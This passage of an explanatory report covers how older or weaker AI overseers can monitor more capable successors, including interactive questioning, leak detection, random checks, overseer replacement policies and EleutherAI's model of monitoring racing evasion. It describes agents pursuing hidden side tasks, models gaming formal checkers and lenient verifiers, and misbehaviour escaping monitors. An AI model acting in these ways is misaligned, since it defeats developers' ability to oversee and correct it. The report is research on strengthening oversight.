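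Reviewers can also question an agent while it is working. *Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that persistent questions from Claude Opus 4.7 reduced agents' completion of hidden side tasks from 46.0% to 20.7%. When GPT-4.1 mini questioned three agents that scored above it on a general capability index, completion still fell by 16.7 percentage points. Questioning also interfered with legitimate work. When agents had no side task, their success at that work fell by an estimated 4 to 9 points, depending on the reviewer.

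A weak reviewer's warning is useful only if someone can act on it. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) simulated used-car sales in which the seller hid a failing transmission. A monitor with only 2 billion parameters read the seller's reasoning and alerted the buyer to any deception. The alerts made buyers more likely to walk away, but the weaker buyers often accepted bad deals even after a warning. A developer could have the same problem if an old overseer flagged work that nobody on staff understood.

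#### Not knowing what to compare

Some failures that look like a lack of ability have a different cause. In Xu (2026), *The Oversight Gap*, reviewers had to decide whether an assistant's reply to one customer contained another customer's personal data. If the wrong customer's address looks like any other address, nothing in the reply gives it away. Xu's formula for the best accuracy that any reviewer of a single record can reach is

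best accuracy = ½ + ½ · TV

Accuracy here is the average of two shares, the share of leaks the reviewer catches and the share of clean replies it correctly clears. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different replies with leaks look from replies without them, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). When TV is 0, even a much more capable reviewer can only guess.

When TV was 1, the leaks were obvious, such as the assistant giving a blood type as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these with no false alarms, but nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged only 60.9%. Xu found no sign that the more capable models did better, although a sample of nine models could have revealed only a large effect. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven of these models from 58.9% to 83.8%,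 closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score.

Reviewers could not detect some leaks from a single reply. They needed to see the same request run again with a different customer's data in the system, because an answer that changes must have depended on that data. Reviewers were right 90.0% of the time when they had a second run and a rule for comparing the two, and 65.8% of the time when they had the second run but no rule. When Xu told them to imagine a second run, they did no better than chance.

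An older overseer might therefore improve a lot if people gave it the right evidence and told it what to look for, but they would need to test it on each task. When Xu used the same approach to detect sycophancy, models scored 83.9% on average, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%.

### Work that stays easy to check

On the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted, a task stays easy to check if the overseer is already on the upper plateau, where more ability would not improve its checking, and if the successor's extra ability doesn't make cheating easier. Comparing two addresses and checking a proof written in a formal language both come close to meeting these conditions. A small program can verify each step of such a proof, however capable the model that found it.

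Mechanical checks cover only what someone has specified. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker tests whether a program meets a written specification. The model started with an average score of 0.022 on held-out problems and soon learned to score higher. But according to the paper, a rising score shows success with the checker and not necessarily progress on the original task. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

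Random checks can also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the capability gap. Suppose a model is asked to multiply two very large tables of numbers. A computer can multiply both the model's answer and the original tables by a random list of zeros and ones, and see whether the results match. This takes far less work than the full multiplication, and a wrong answer passes at most half the time. If the check is repeated ten times, a wrong answer passes all ten less than once in 1,000 attempts, as long as the model cannot predict the random lists.

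*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea to a person questioning a stronger model. However persuasive the model's explanation is, the person accepts an answer only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. That limit has to hold whatever the model has said earlier, since its answers can influence the next question.

Developers have no such check for much of what they want to know, such as whether a research plan is wise or whether a model has done its best. Even a good check can be too narrow. In Xu's experiments, comparing only the information that the customer had asked for caught 99.7% of leaks in that information but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the entire reply caught 90.4% of those other leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

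### Keeping, replacing or retraining the overseer

With each new release, a developer can keep its old overseer, replace it with a newer model, or retrain it on new examples.

#### Keeping the same overseer

Freezing a trusted model preserves the evidence for trusting it, but its skill falls further behind that of newer models. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) reports that as training changed an image generator, a frozen judge agreed less and less with an outside panel about the quality of the generator's images. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that a frozen verifier made more errors as the model it was checking improved, and that updating both together gave better results on all five benchmarks. In both studies the verifier's judgements also guided the other model's training, which is a harder test than reviewing finished work.

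#### Promoting each new model

Replacing the overseer every generation keeps the gap small but adds links to the chain. The table below shows the chance that each generation receives sound oversight, using the earlier example of a 600-point advantage and generations 100 points apart. For the replacement policy, this is the chance that every link up to that point has held.

| Generation | Same overseer throughout | New overseer each generation |
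|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% |
| 3 | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 76% | 80% |

Replacement becomes the better policy only in the fourth generation. By then, replacing the overseer once, after the second generation, would be better than either policy, at 83%. Over a longer period, even small risks at each link add up to a large one. At 94.7% per link, the chance that the whole chain has held drops below half after 13 links.

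A missed flaw can also do more harm in a chain, because the faulty second-generation model then reviews the third. If the original overseer reviews every generation, missing a flaw in the second doesn't make it any worse at reviewing the third. A chain also requires the developer to establish that each promoted model can be trusted, and the developer may have only a few months of experience with it. Adding steps doesn't help with every task. The intermediate models that Burns and colleagues used as teachers helped with chess but not with reward modelling.

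*Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a cautious rule for making such a change. A new verifier takes over only if it meets three conditions:

1. It improves on the type of test example that the current verifier handles worst.
2. It wins more comparisons than it loses on examples kept aside for the decision.
3. It does not get worse by more than a fixed amount on any existing type.

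Otherwise the current verifier stays. A developer could use a similar rule for overseers, although it tests only skill, not whether the new model would report misconduct honestly. The allowance in the third condition could also let losses build up. If each replacement is allowed to be two percentage points worse than the one before it, ten replacements could lower the detection rate for some type of misconduct from 90% to 70%. The developer could prevent this by comparing every candidate with both the original overseer and the current one.

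#### Retraining on new examples

Retraining can keep an old model familiar with its successors' work without handing oversight to a new model. The developer has to repeat some of the trust tests afterwards, and the results depend heavily on who labels the new examples.

In the image experiments, researchers updated the judge after every 2,000 steps of training, using labels it had produced itself. Its agreement with the outside panel recovered briefly after each update, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds as the judge's labels got worse.

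Training the reviewer together with the model under review carries another risk. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that a network that does both jobs can raise its reward by judging more leniently. The paper's remedies include training the reviewer on examples with known answers as well as recent samples of the model's work, and penalising it for approving too much.

In *CoVerRL* (2026), a generator and a verifier improved together without outside labels. The verifier learned by contrasting the generator's most common answer to each question with its less common ones, and the rewards remained more than 90% accurate. This can work if the most common answer is usually right. It would be a poor way to train an overseer to recognise misconduct, because if a successor misbehaved consistently, misconduct would be the most common answer. Labels from people or mechanical checks are safer, but people are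 slow and many kinds of work have no mechanical checks.

### A race between monitoring and evasion

The contests above treat each generation separately, but AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a problem that nobody catches can spread to later generations. In 2026 EleutherAI published a mathematical model of this process. It divides the work that AI does in developing new AI into two pools, cooperative and uncooperative. Work is *uncooperative* if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce more such work in future systems.

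The central version of the model makes these assumptions:

- At the start, 5% of AI work is uncooperative, and existing monitoring covers half of it.
- About 6% of cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, which EleutherAI calls leakage.
- Apart from leakage, both kinds of work reproduce themselves equally well.
- A unit of uncooperative work contributes twice as much to evasion as a unit of cooperative work contributes to monitoring.
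- Growth in automation creates new kinds of failure that existing monitoring misses, even if no system is trying to evade it.

The share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers is

coverage = m / (m + e)

where m is the accumulated stock of monitoring methods and e is the stock of ways to escape them, whether deliberate or not. If the two are equal, coverage is 50%.

Under these assumptions the uncooperative share does not stay at 5%. It rises and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as the threshold for high risk. A rough calculation from the model's equations shows why it stops there. With 75% of the work cooperative, monitoring grows by about 0.75 units for each unit of automation. New kinds of failure add 1 unit to the other side, and deliberate evasion adds 2 × 0.25. Coverage is then

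0.75 / (0.75 + 1 + 0.5) ≈ 33%

At any time developers have fixed only about 56% of the problems they know of, so they intercept around 19% of uncooperative work and 81% gets through. The uncooperative share of new work is therefore

0.81 × (0.25 + 0.062 × 0.75) / 0.96 ≈ 25%

The first term in the brackets is uncooperative work producing more of the same, and the second is leakage. The factor of 0.96 accounts for work that safeguards block and discard. The new work has the same uncooperative share as the existing pool, so the share stops changing.

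About three times as much monitoring would keep the share below 10%. Fixing known problems six times faster would also keep it below 10%, but further speedups have diminishing returns. Even extremely fast fixing would leave the share at about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't noticed.

These numbers depend on inputs that nobody has measured well. EleutherAI has no direct evidence that monitoring covers half of misbehaviour, and it chose the factor of two for evasion without strong reasons. It also assumes that all current misbehaviour reproduces itself, which it acknowledges is not true. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. When EleutherAI varied the main inputs across plausible ranges, 35% of the simulated futures stayed below the 10% threshold. The model is more useful for identifying which factors matter, such as the leakage rate,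 than for predicting outcomes.

It also suggests that a low rate of observed misbehaviour should be only mildly reassuring. Of the futures in which developers had observed no more misbehaviour than today by the time AI contributed as much as people to AI development, 60% stayed below the threshold, compared with 29% of those in which they had observed more.

The model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same old AI, because monitoring methods improve while the AI stays the same. EleutherAI found this pattern in Anthropic's published evaluations, where a given AI's misbehaviour score tended to rise as the company adopted newer versions of an audit. A developer should therefore re-audit its old overseer with each new set of tests. If several rounds of better tests found nothing more, the developer would have more reason to trust the overseer than when it was new.

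EleutherAI suggests using older, better-proven systems for AI development instead of the newest ones, but it did not simulate this policy. Its equations assume all cooperative AI work is equally good at building monitoring methods, so they can't show whether an older model's greater reliability would make up for its weaker monitoring.
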